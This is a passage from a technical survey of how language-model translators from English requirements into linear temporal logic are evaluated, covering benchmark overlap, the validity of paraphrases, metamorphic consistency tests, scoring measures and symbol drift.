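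Andresel and colleagues provide the best evidence on overlap because they tested LTLGuard with and without the overlapping examples. Before translating a sentence, LTLGuard searches a store of lifted examples for the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt. It also restricts the model's output to valid LTL syntax. The store has 137 examples, and 15 of them share templates with 42% of the test sentences. When Andresel and colleagues removed those 15 and changed nothing else, strict accuracy fell from 75.0% to 50.0%, or from 27 sentences to 18.

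Under lenient scoring, the drop was smaller, from 77.8% to 63.9%. So the overlapping examples did two things. They helped the model find a defensible formula, and they showed it which defensible formula the expert preferred. The sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" illustrates the second effect. Its reference is

G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c)

which requires *c* whenever at least one of the two is false. With a near-copy of the sentence in its store, LTLGuard returned this formula. Without it, the output was

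G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c)

which requires *c* only when both are false. Many people would read the sentence that way, but measured against the reference it is a weakening error. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula attached to the stored example, the output changed to match.

This kind of retrieval is legitimate in practice. A company whose requirements follow a few standard forms should store examples of them, and the higher score may be a fair forecast for that company, though it is a poor one for sentences with a new form. Both scores are also imprecise because they come from only 36 sentences. A 95% confidence interval around 50.0% runs from about 34% to 66%. One of the sentences is effectively impossible to translate. It includes the words "but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", and Andresel and colleagues couldn't work out what it meant even with the reference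 formula.

### Sentences from books and papers

Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, wanted requirements that people had written for purposes other than testing a translator, so they took 306 items from Greenman and colleagues' study of human misconceptions and 141 from textbooks and a survey. They tested seven general-purpose models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to Gemini-2.5-Flash, and gave the models the names of the propositions so that a model checker could test the output for equivalence.

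The models received three kinds of prompt. The minimal one described the task briefly, and the detailed one added the grammar and meaning of LTL. The third asked the model to complete a Python program in which each operator is a constructor, so the model builds a formula by nesting function calls instead of writing symbols. Averaged over all models and prompts, only 24.4% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. The average was 24.8% for the textbook items and 23.9% for the misconception items.

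That average includes weak models with minimal prompts, and roughly half of all outputs weren't valid LTL. Results were much better with the Python prompt. In their discussion, Danso and colleagues report just over 61% for the strongest models with this prompt, while their summary table gives a best result of 72.13% for a Claude Sonnet model. The higher figure may come from a single favorable combination of settings.

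In Danso and colleagues' results, the reference implied the output in 34.45% of cases, the output implied the reference in 31.51%, and both held in 24.37%. Subtracting the cases where both held leaves about 10% weakening errors, where the output requires too little, and 7% strengthening errors, where it requires too much. They interpret these figures as a tendency to over-specify, but by their own definitions weakening errors were more common.

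Danso and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the public datasets in training, which would make the scores too high. They also tested Claude 4.5 on 56 security requirements from the VERIFY corpus, after simplifying the wording. Its best score when given the proposition names was 59.38%, but this leaves out outputs that were malformed or used the wrong propositions. Apparently 24 of the 56 were excluded, since 59.38% is 19 out of 32 and the other two scores in the same comparison also fit a total of 32. If the excluded outputs count as failures, the score is 34%. On 56 of the misconception items, far fewer outputs seem to have been excluded, and counting them as failures only lowers the best score from 53.85% to 50%.

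None of these LTL tests includes a current frontier model. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5, is more than a year old. The scores are useful for comparing kinds of test set, but are a poor guide to how well today's best translator would do.

### A large generated corpus

VERIFY starts from the formulas, the reverse of the usual order. A program generates them at random, and Spot filters out those that are invalid or trivial. Fixed rules turn each remaining formula into a restricted form of English, such as "Always(IF system_ready THEN (check_a Until check_b))". DeepSeek-R1 then gives each proposition a meaning in one of 13 domains, such as home automation or medical devices, and writes the requirement as ordinary prose. This process produced more than 200,000 requirements.

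Quansah and colleagues read 10,000 of these and found errors in fewer than 1%. Llama 3.3 checked 18% of the corpus and rated over 97% of that sample correct, but they acknowledge that one language model may miss another's mistakes. The bigger concern is that the requirements may not resemble real ones. They average 55 words and almost ten temporal operators, whereas the loading-bay formula has two.

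The best model, a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, produced an equivalent formula for 31.5% of the test sentences. NeuroNL2LTL's result was similar, at 27.8% on requirements from thirteen domains. Complexity explains part of the difficulty, since a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 35.4% on the shallowest formulas and 15.2% on the most deeply nested. But even the shallowest were much harder for Llama than lifted VLTL-Bench sentences were for T5. Here the model has to find the propositions in long prose as well as get the logic right. Without the list of what each proposition means, Llama's overall score fell from 28.2% to 7.7%.

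Quansah and colleagues used 80% of the corpus for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, with every domain represented in each part. They didn't separate the formulas, so a formula with more than one English version can appear in both the training and test data. They also ran a stricter test, training Llama on twelve domains and having it translate requirements from the thirteenth.

| Domain | Included in training | Left out of training |
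|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 27.5% | 19.2% |
| Home automation | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| Finance | 25.8% | 16.7% |

The translator gave between a quarter and a third fewer correct answers in an unfamiliar domain. One generator produced all the formulas and one model wrote all the English, so the drop comes from the new subject matter alone. Requirements written by people would also differ in style.

### Generated and human wording

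To compare generated and human wording, Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020) built two sets of 1,000 sentences in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*. A grammar with a vocabulary of 44 words generated one set. For the other, six paid annotators watched simulated robots and described the robots' actions, using 266 different words. The researchers trained their translator on sentences paired with demonstrations, without the correct formulas.

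Its best version scored 85.3% on the generated sentences and 83.3% on the human ones. This test counted a formula as successful if the three demonstrations for the sentence satisfied it, so the formula "true" would always pass. For the generated sentences, Wang and colleagues could also check equivalence with a reference formula, and the same version scored 4.0% on that check. A model trained conventionally, on correct formulas, scored 91.3%. The human sentences have no reference formulas, so the similar scores on the first test can't establish whether the translator was as accurate on human wording as on generated wording.

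Three years later, Pan and colleagues made a more informative comparison by fine-tuning BART-large, a language model with 406 million parameters, on either human or generated commands and testing it on human commands in both cases. GPT-3 produced the generated commands by paraphrasing structured English.

| Training data | Drone | Moving between rooms | Picking up objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human commands | 90.8% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
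| Structured English with GPT-3 paraphrases | 69.4% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Structured English only | 29.4% | 52.5% | 80.4% |

The gap between the first two rows is 15 to 21 percentage points. Differences in the amount of data may explain some of it, since the generated sets for the second and third tasks had only 594 and 55 examples, compared with thousands of human commands for moving between rooms. But the gap was largest for the drone, even though its two sets were similar in size (about 5,900 generated and 4,900 human commands). Exact-match scoring may have rejected a few correct formulas in every row.

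The translator's task was also easier than most, because Pan and colleagues restricted its output to the formulas that occur in each dataset, which number 343, 39 or 5. Although no formula in the test was new to it, its error rate on drone commands rose from about one in eleven to almost one in three when its training sentences came from a program and GPT-3 instead of people. Testing it on more generated commands would have hidden most of that difference.

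## What makes a rewording a valid test

Testers must show that rewordings still require the same formula before they can count a drop in accuracy against a translator. When Pan and colleagues used GPT-3 to reword training commands, at least one rewording no longer required the robot to go anywhere. If a paraphrase test included such a sentence, a translator that translated it correctly would return a formula that differs from the reference, and the test would mark it wrong.

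### The condition

Let R(s) be the set of formulas that a competent reader could fairly give for a sentence s, counting equivalent formulas as one, and let s′ be a rewording of s. What s′ has to satisfy depends on what the test measures:

- In an accuracy test, the reference formula φ must be the only fair reading of the rewording: R(s′) = {φ}.
- In a consistency test, which compares the two outputs with each other, both sentences must have the same readings: R(s′) = R(s).

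When the original is ambiguous, a rewording can meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, a rewording of the loading-bay rule might end with "until a supervisor gives the all-clear, or for good if nobody ever does". This ending calls for W rather than U, so the rewording suits an accuracy test with the W formula as reference. It would be unfair in a consistency test, because a translator could reasonably use U for the original and W for the rewording.

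The table applies the accuracy condition to four variants, taking W as the agreed reading of "until". In trace B, from earlier, the robot drives back in after the alarm stops but before any all-clear. In a new trace, E, the alarm sounds at state 0 while the robot is in the bay, and the robot leaves at once and stays out.

| Wording | Formula | Trace B | Trace E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the loading bay until a supervisor gives the all-clear" | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) | violated | violated |
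| "Every time the alarm sounds, keep out of the loading bay until a supervisor gives the all-clear" | the same | violated | violated |
| "Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the loading bay unless a supervisor gives the all-clear" | G((alarm ∧ ¬clear) → ¬bay) | satisfied | violated |
| "Until a supervisor gives the all-clear, stay out of the loading bay whenever the alarm sounds" | (alarm → ¬bay) W clear | satisfied | violated |
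| "After the alarm sounds, stay out of the loading bay until a supervisor gives the all-clear" | the original formula, or G(alarm → X(¬bay W clear)) | violated | depends on the reading |

Only "Every time" gives a valid test. The most natural reading of "unless" is as an exception to a rule that applies only while the alarm is sounding, so the robot may return as soon as the noise stops. Some readers would disagree, since logicians also call the operator W "unless". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an aerospace requirement in which a navigation system must average two angles "unless" it switches to a single module or regains GPS. The paper's reference formula translates "unless" as U, and GPT-4o's plain exception is counted as an error. But U also requires the system to eventually switch or regain GPS, which the English doesn't,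 so GPT-4o's reading seems at least as fair as the paper's.

Moving "whenever" changes the formula, even though almost every word stays the same. The "until" clause now covers the whole rule, so the first all-clear ends the duty permanently. The new formula is weaker than the reference, so a translator that correctly translated the reworded sentence would be marked as making a weakening error. Fushimi and colleagues found that the meaning of "while avoiding A" also depends on which part of the sentence it attaches to.

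The word "after" doesn't specify whether a requirement starts in the same state as its trigger or in the next one. Andresel and colleagues expected "After p, always q" to translate to G(p → G q), but their tool returned G(p → X G q). They list the sentence as ambiguous.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Consistency tests are a form of metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering for cases where nobody has the correct output to hand. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. To test a program that computes squares, for example, one can check that x and −x give the same result without knowing what x² is. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs.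 For a translator f, the rule is

s′ is a valid rewording of s ⇒ f(s′) ≡ f(s)

where ≡ means logical equivalence. A company could run this test on thousands of its own requirements without writing a single reference formula.

A translator can satisfy the rule without being correct. Andresel and colleagues point out that a translator would be perfectly robust and always wrong if it turned every request-and-response sentence into GF(p ∧ q). Cho and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, covering four language tasks, none of which was translation into logic. In roughly 27% of the tests, the outputs had the expected relation even though the answer to the original input was wrong.

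The other weakness is that the left-hand side of the implication may be false. If s′ isn't a valid rewording, a difference between the outputs proves nothing. When Cho and colleagues examined 967 reported violations by hand, only 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that had changed the input too much or too little. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) tested Google Translate and Bing by deleting inessential words from sentences, and about 65% of the errors it reported were genuine.

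Tests on program code largely avoid this problem. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) covers changes such as renaming variables, adding redundant brackets and swapping the two sides of an "and". Unlike English, the code's language has rules that guarantee these changes don't affect a circuit's behavior.

### Kinds of rewording

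The same edit can preserve the correct output in one task and change it in another. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from the literature, and two of them involve a change of tense. The output should stay the same in sentiment analysis but change in question answering. In another relation, the output should stay the same after a "when" clause is moved, which is a risky assumption for temporal logic. A tester therefore has to check each kind of edit again for each new task.

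| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition names | "Whenever the door opens, keep the fan off until a technician resets it" | The formulas should match only after renaming |
| Synonyms | "siren" for "alarm" | The warehouse may have both, as separate conditions |
| Syntax | the "until" clause moves to the front | The scope of an operator changes |
| Pronouns | "until a supervisor gives it the all-clear" | "It" could be the robot or the bay |
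| Spelling | "do now enter" for "do not enter" | The typo produces a different command |
| Temporal expressions | "once" for "whenever" | The rule may cover only the first alarm |

Changing the proposition names in a sentence changes what it is about, so it isn't really a paraphrase. Andresel and colleagues test renaming separately from rephrasing. Their renaming set includes "Every order is eventually shipped" and "Every error is eventually logged", which should give formulas of the same shape. Their rephrasing set pairs sentences such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "No request remains ungranted", which should give the same formula.

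Synonyms for nouns mainly test lifting and grounding, and they don't appear in the input of a translator that receives lifted sentences. Changes to syntax and temporal expressions test the logic itself, but they are also the most likely to be invalid. A test set can therefore contain very few invalid rewordings simply because most of them only swap nouns. Reporting a separate score for each kind of change would show when this is the case.

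### Writing the variants

One way to produce variants is to reword an existing sentence. The results tend to sound natural, but they keep any ambiguity in the original, and the person or model rewording it may resolve that ambiguity incorrectly. The alternative is to write new sentences from the formula. This avoids the original's ambiguity, though the writer can still misread the formula.

Sentences written from a formula may also be unusually easy to translate back. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write English versions of mathematical statements in the proof languages Isabelle and Lean, then had both models formalize the results. In seven of eight comparisons, the first output was closer to the reference by BLEU score than when the models worked from the original English, though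 a closer match doesn't make an output correct. This suggests that the new sentences retain traces of the formal text, which could make a translator tested on them look more robust than it is.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control* (2026) combines both methods and is the most informative study of paraphrase validity for LTL. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues used Spot to generate 897 different formulas and added 578 equivalent rewrites, for a total of 1,475. They used fixed grammatical rules to turn each formula into a stiff English sentence, such as "prop_1 holds until prop_2 holds". GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-Chat then each paraphrased all of these sentences, bringing the number of sentences to 5,900.

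The paraphrasing prompt had seven rules. Four protected the meaning by barring the models from changing it, adding or removing conditions, assuming anything about the domain, or changing the proposition names. Two encouraged variety by requiring genuine rewording and barring the models from copying the sentence structure unless necessary. The last required them to output only the sentence. The rules for variety conflict with those protecting the meaning, because in a deeply nested temporal sentence the structure is often all that shows which operator applies to what.

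Five models then translated the sentences. Whenever none of them produced a formula equivalent to the reference, Bayat and colleagues had people review the paraphrase and change it if necessary. The reviewers ended up rewriting 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average success rate by 9.28 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 10.65 points with them. The final scores were:

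| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Without examples, the five models scored about 48% on average before the rewriting and 57% after it. The rewritten sentences had all been chosen for review because they scored zero. If the averages cover all 5,900 sentences, the gain implies that the models got about 42% of the rewritten ones right. Bad wording had evidently caused many failures, but the models still got most of these sentences wrong after people had fixed them.

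The 29.3% only approximates the share of invalid paraphrases. Some of the rewritten sentences may have been merely unclear, and an invalid paraphrase escaped review if even one model returned the reference formula, perhaps by misreading the sentence. Reviewing only the failures also meant corrections could raise the scores but hardly lower them. Checking a random sample of the paraphrases that some model got "right" would have shown how many invalid ones remained. The formulas were random and could be very complex, with up to 80 nodes, so the rate for everyday requirements is probably lower.

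### Checking the variants

The easiest check to run is embedding similarity. A model turns each sentence into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are, with 1 as the maximum. Moore and Shah report similarities of about 62% to 78% between their generated sentences and the originals, and take this as confirmation that the meaning was preserved, but it is weak evidence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two nearly identical sentences have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. No threshold could accept the valid pair and reject the negated one.

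Part of the trouble is that these measures were built around the usual definition of semantic similarity, which rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation (*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*, 2025). *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) identifies swapped roles, changed attachment and changed scope as other edits that alter the meaning but barely the wording. All three unsuitable loading-bay variants have the same topic as the original and nearly the same words, so they would probably pass.

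Entailment is closer to what the condition demands. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a small language model to estimate the probability of entailment in each direction and keep the lower value:

M(x, x′) = min(P(E | x, x′), P(E | x′, x))

Here x is the original, x′ is the variant, and P(E | x, x′) is the estimated probability that x entails x′. Taking the minimum matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. The original loading-bay sentence entails the "unless" version, since a robot that stays out until the all-clear also stays out while the alarm is sounding without an all-clear. The "unless" version does not entail the original. A one-way check could therefore accept this variant, but the minimum should be low if the model detects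 the difference.

Chen and Besenk accepted a variant if M was above 0.08, a very low threshold. They chose it partly by how many test failures survived at each threshold, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. Human annotators judged 179 of the 189 accepted variants (94.7%) valid, but the filter also rejected 66 valid ones. "Valid" meant only that a text kept its label, such as positive or negative for a film review. One of their example variants, which scored 0.65, changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". An equivalent addition to a requirement would be a new condition. Even a stricter threshold would probably miss differences that everyday English leaves vague, such as U versus W or a delay of one step.

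Back-translation turns a formula back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a language model to do this for signal temporal logic. A judge then scores logical structure, temporal operators, time bounds and overall meaning separately, so a wrong time bound can be detected even if the overall score is high. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) also formalizes the new English, though not in temporal logic. For an infusion pump with 144 requirements, the wording changed in back-translation, but after repairs the second formalization had exactly the same meaning as the first.

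A round trip can still miss an error. If a model renders both U and W as "until", the English looks right whichever operator the formula contains. Testers also risk circularity if they use the translator under test to check its own paraphrases, because discarding every paraphrase that it translates into a different formula would remove the cases on which it fails. Bayat and colleagues avoided this by using failed translations only to decide which sentences people should read.

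The most direct check is to have experts write a formula for the rewording without seeing the original or the reference, and then test for equivalence with a tool like Spot. But the researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested got 28% of such formulas wrong. If two people with that error rate worked independently, both would be right only about half the time (0.72² ≈ 0.52), so many valid paraphrases would fail the check. Experts' mistakes also aren't independent. Both people might forget the outer G and agree on a wrong formula, or both might add it out of habit and pass an invalid paraphrase that has lost its "always".

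Asking about traces may be more reliable. When the same researchers judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, only four of 116 answers showed a misconception. Those questions started from a formula rather than English, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, asking annotators whether the robot breaks the reworded rule in traces B and E would expose all three problem variants above. It wouldn't reveal a change from W to U, because both traces already violate the original.

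Agreement between annotators shows that they apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. The two experts in the study by Aruta and colleagues initially disagreed on only three of 599 translations, yet one output they eventually accepted had the two sides of every U swapped. Chen and Besenk's annotators agreed less, with a chance-corrected score of 0.50. Raw percentage agreement is especially misleading when most variants are valid, because two annotators who each accept 95% of variants at random will agree about 90% of the time.

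### How much of a drop could be an artifact

Suppose a translator gets 900 of 1,000 original sentences right and 820 of 1,000 rewordings, one for each original. Accuracy falls by 8 points, from 90% to 82%. If 50 of the rewordings (5%) are invalid, their effect on this drop depends on how the translator handled them.

| What happened with the 50 invalid rewordings | Accuracy on the other 950, original → reworded | Real drop |
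|---|---|---|
| All 50 originals right, all 50 rewordings marked wrong | 850 → 820 correct (89.5% → 86.3%) | 3.2 points |
| 45 originals right, all 50 rewordings marked wrong | 855 → 820 correct (90.0% → 86.3%) | 3.7 points |
| 45 originals right, all 50 rewordings marked right | 855 → 770 correct (90.0% → 81.1%) | 8.9 points |

In the worst case, invalid rewordings account for 5 points of the 8-point drop. If they fall on easy and hard sentences alike, as in the middle row, they account for 4.5 points. The last row shows that invalid rewordings can also hide part of the real drop, because a translator that returns a familiar formula despite the changed wording gets credit for 50 sentences it mistranslated.

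Invalid rewordings can account for at most as many points of a drop as their percentage of the test set. If they made up 8% of the set, they could explain the entire drop in this example, and Bayat and colleagues had to rewrite a far larger share of their paraphrases than that. Testers usually estimate the share from a sample. If they check 200 rewordings and find 10 invalid, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%, so the whole drop could still be an artifact. If they check 1,000 and find 50 invalid, the interval narrows to about 4% to 6.5%, and at least some of the drop must be real.

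## How accuracy and consistency change under paraphrase

A tester with valid rewordings can score a translator's outputs in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose there are n requirements with m wordings each. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the translator's formula for wording j of requirement i is equivalent to the reference formula, and 0 if it isn't.

| Measure | Definition |
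|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, A | (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j): the share of all sentences that the translator gets right |
| Accuracy drop | A₀ − A, where A₀ is the clean accuracy on the originals and A covers only the rewordings |
| Consistency, C | (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the share of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of wordings of requirement i that receive equivalent formulas |
| All-variants accuracy, V | (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ c(i, j): the share of requirements for which every wording comes out right |

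Researchers who study text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into database queries, call the accuracy drop the "robustness gap", according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026).

Suppose a translator is given ten requirements, each worded five ways, and gets five of the 50 translations wrong. Its mean accuracy is 90% no matter which five are wrong, but the other scores depend on how the errors are spread across the requirements.

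| Where the five errors fall | Mean accuracy | All-variants accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement, with the same wrong formula each time | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| One requirement, with five different wrong formulas | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Five requirements, one error in each | 90% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, four of the five formulas for each affected requirement match, so six of the ten pairs agree. For half its requirements, a company using this translator would get the right formula only if the engineer happened to avoid the one bad wording. In the first row, the translator gets nine requirements right however people phrase them, and always gets the tenth wrong.

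In general, all-variants accuracy V lies between 1 − m(1 − A) and A, because a failed requirement accounts for at least one error and at most m. V also falls as testers add wordings. If every wording had an independent 10% chance of failing, V would be 59% with five wordings and 12% with twenty, so testers have to report the number of wordings with the score. The accuracy drop has a different weakness, because it is zero if rewording breaks eight translations and repairs eight others.

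### Variation between runs

Language models can give different answers to the same sentence, so a tester first needs to know how much the output varies without any paraphrasing. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each in separate sessions. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, with 83% of its formulas judged correct, but the least consistent. Only 37% of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement matched, compared with 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was almost as accurate (81%).

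Much of that inconsistency probably comes from differences in notation. Newcomb and Ochoa ignored differences in proposition names and redundant brackets but otherwise required identical structure, so p → q and ¬p ∨ q counted as a mismatch. An accuracy of 83% means an average of 4.15 correct formulas out of five. If the correct formulas for each requirement were equivalent to one another, four would give six agreeing pairs out of ten and five would give all ten, so consistency measured by equivalence would have been at least 66%. They may not always have been equivalent, because some outputs merged several conditions into one proposition. *SQLStructEval* (2026) addresses this issue in SQL by checking separately whether repeated queries return the right result and whether they have the same structure.

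Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero doesn't always make the output repeatable. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, still got different SQL queries across runs at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and averaged five runs. A fair paraphrase test translates each wording several times and compares agreement between different wordings with agreement between repeated runs of the same wording. If repeated runs of a single sentence agree 70% of the time and different wordings agree 65% of the time, rewording accounts for only about five percentage points of the disagreement.

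### LTLGuard's renaming and rewording tests

The most detailed published results on paraphrase in LTL come from Andresel and colleagues, who printed nearly every formula their tool, LTLGuard, produced. They tested three configurations, all running on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024. V1 is the model alone with a short prompt. V6 adds retrieved examples, a syntax constraint and error messages from a parser. V7 also puts the LTL grammar in the prompt.

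The renaming test has six sentences of the form "Every request is eventually granted", about requests, messages, button presses, orders, errors and tasks. All six should translate to G(p → F q), with different names for p and q. V6 got all six right. V1 got three right and translated the sentences about messages, orders and tasks as GF *delivered*, GF *shipped* and GF *completed*. V7 got four right and made the same mistake with messages and tasks. Changing the nouns and verbs was enough to cause this strengthening error, in which GF *delivered* requires deliveries to go on forever even if nobody ever sends a message.

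For the rewording test, Andresel and colleagues wrote two groups of three sentences with the same meaning.

| Sentence | V1 | V6 | V7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is eventually granted | correct | correct | correct |
| No request remains ungranted | correct | G(request → FG granted) | correct |
| Every request will eventually be granted | correct | correct | correct |
| Every message is eventually delivered | GF delivered | correct | GF delivered |
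| No message is left undelivered | G(X d → F d) | G delivered | G delivered |
| Every message will sooner or later be delivered | GF delivered | correct | correct |

V1 scores 2/3 for robustness on the second group because two of its three formulas agree, although all three are wrong. The one that differs, G(X d → F d), is the worst formula in the table. If *d* holds in the next state, it holds in some later state, so the formula is true of every trace. The other wrong formulas are all too strong. For example, V6's formula for "No request remains ungranted" requires that after a request, *granted* eventually becomes true and stays true forever.

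Most of the errors are in the two negative sentences, where four of six translations are wrong, compared with three of twelve for the positive sentences. V6 and V7 tie for the highest mean accuracy, with four of six sentences correct, but V6 gets neither group of paraphrases entirely right, while V7 and the less accurate V1 each get one. Andresel and colleagues call V6 the most robust configuration, which fits the results of the renaming test better than these.

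### Rewording a requirement within a set

Andresel and colleagues also reworded one requirement in a set of three. The set says that every request must be granted, that requests will not be granted, and that some request will be made, so it contradicts itself. LTLGuard translates the three together, ideally as

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

and a satisfiability checker then looks for a conflict. For the original wording, the formula was correct and the checker found the conflict. Five rewordings of the middle requirement gave these formulas:

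| Wording of the middle requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| "requests are not granted" | correct |
| "no request shall be granted" | G ¬request in place of G ¬granted |
| "requests shall not be granted" | G ¬request in place of G ¬granted |
| "requests are never granted" | V7 correct; V6 joins the three parts with "or" |
| "requests will never be granted" | V7 correct; V6 joins the three parts with "or" |

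G ¬request means that nobody ever makes a request. This contradicts the requirement that someone will, so the checker still reports a conflict, but for the wrong reason. Anyone who recorded only the checker's result would conclude that the rewording had no effect. Andresel and colleagues reasonably count this as a translation error that the checker helped to expose, though the checker could help only because the third requirement was present.

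The version with "or" is more dangerous because it is true of every trace. If a request ever occurs, the third part holds. If none occurs, the first part holds, since there is nothing to grant. A checker would find no conflict in it, so a contradictory set of requirements would pass. The paraphrase that caused this error only changed "are not" to "are never".

### What six sentences can settle

V6 scored 6/6 in the renaming test, but a much less reliable translator could have done the same. If the true success rate is p, the chance of six successes in a row is p⁶. A 95% confidence interval includes every p for which this chance is at least 2.5%, so it runs from 0.025^(1/6), or about 54%, to 100%. The intervals for the other two scores are wider, at roughly 12% to 88% for 3/6 and 22% to 96% for 4/6, and all three overlap.

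Comparing V1 and V6 sentence by sentence doesn't help much in deciding which is better. They differ on three sentences, all in V6's favor. If neither were better, three differences would all point the same way a quarter of the time. Even with no errors, a translator needs 36 answers before the lower end of the interval reaches 90%. The sentences also have to be a fair sample of the requirements people will write, and six sentences with "every" and "eventually" provide no information about how a translator handles "until".

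Extra wordings of the same requirement add less information than extra requirements. In the earlier example, 45 correct translations out of 50 would give an interval of 78% to 97% if all 50 were independent. But if one requirement failed five times for the same reason, the evidence is closer to nine successes out of ten, which gives an interval of about 55% to almost 100%. The study that reworded 1,475 generated formulas, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, accounts for this when relating success to formula complexity. It treats all wordings of equivalent formulas as one cluster when calculating standard errors.

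### SoLT and symbol drift

Larger paraphrase tests exist for logics without temporal operators. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that state several facts and rules and ask a question about them. A language model translates the text into first-order logic or a related formal language, and a solver works out the answer. A translation counts as correct if the solver's answer is right, so a wrong formula can pass by luck.

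In a pilot with GPT-4, the puzzles were edited by hand, with at most two changes in each. Replacing a name with a pronoun or an indirect description lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on average, and using synonyms lowered it by 22. Changing a word's part of speech lowered accuracy by 13 points, and changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, lowered it by 11. These edits could rank differently for translation into temporal logic, which depends more on sentence structure.

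They then built a benchmark, SoLT, by automating the edits. A program finds every expression that occurs at least twice in a puzzle and collects alternatives from two databases of synonyms and paraphrases. For whole sentences, it gets rewrites from a language model. It discards any new sentence whose embedding similarity to the original is below 0.90. A language model then chooses one version of each sentence so that the same concept appears in as many forms as possible. Three occurrences of "student" in a puzzle might become "student", "pupil" and "learner".

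Three annotators with doctoral-level training also checked the rewordings, comparing 100 pairs from each dataset and giving average ratings between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5. In a separate test with 200 puzzles, human participants answered 94% of the reworded versions correctly and 96% or 98% of the originals (the printed counts don't add up, so it isn't clear which). Bad rewordings could therefore explain a drop of a few points in accuracy, but the models lost far more than that. The table averages the models' scores over six tasks.

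| Model | Original puzzles | Reworded | Reworded, with a concept table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.7% | 57.5% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.0% | 36.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.7% | 30.6% | 36.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute most of the loss to symbol drift, in which a translator gives one concept two or more names. If a rule is about Student(x) and a fact is about Pupil(x), the solver can't connect them. They measured drift as the average number of extra names per concept. For GPT-4, drift was never above 0.06 on the original puzzles but ranged from 0.30 to 0.59 on the reworded ones. Accuracy also fell steadily as they reworded more sentences in each puzzle.

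The last column of the table supports this explanation. In that setting, the model has to keep a list of concepts as it translates, recording all the expressions for each concept under a single name. This recovered about 23 of the 30 points GPT-4 had lost. Some of the gain may have other causes, because the list also raised GPT-4's score on the original puzzles by almost three points. Li and colleagues checked the errors by hand in two settings and found that better naming had fixed about half of them. Simply telling the models, with examples, to use the same name for the same concept made no significant difference.

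Llama-3-8B often failed to follow the format of the list, but fine-tuning on 600 translations with such lists helped. It then scored 60.7% on the reworded puzzles, compared with 38.0% after similar training without the lists. All of these models are old, and a current one might use names consistently without help.

### What drift does to a set of temporal formulas

Symbol drift matters in temporal logic when several requirements mention the same condition. Suppose the warehouse has a battery rule as well as the loading-bay rule:

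- "Whenever a battery overheats, the alarm must sound at once": G(overheat → alarm)
- "Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the loading bay until a supervisor gives the all-clear": G(alarm → (¬bay W clear))

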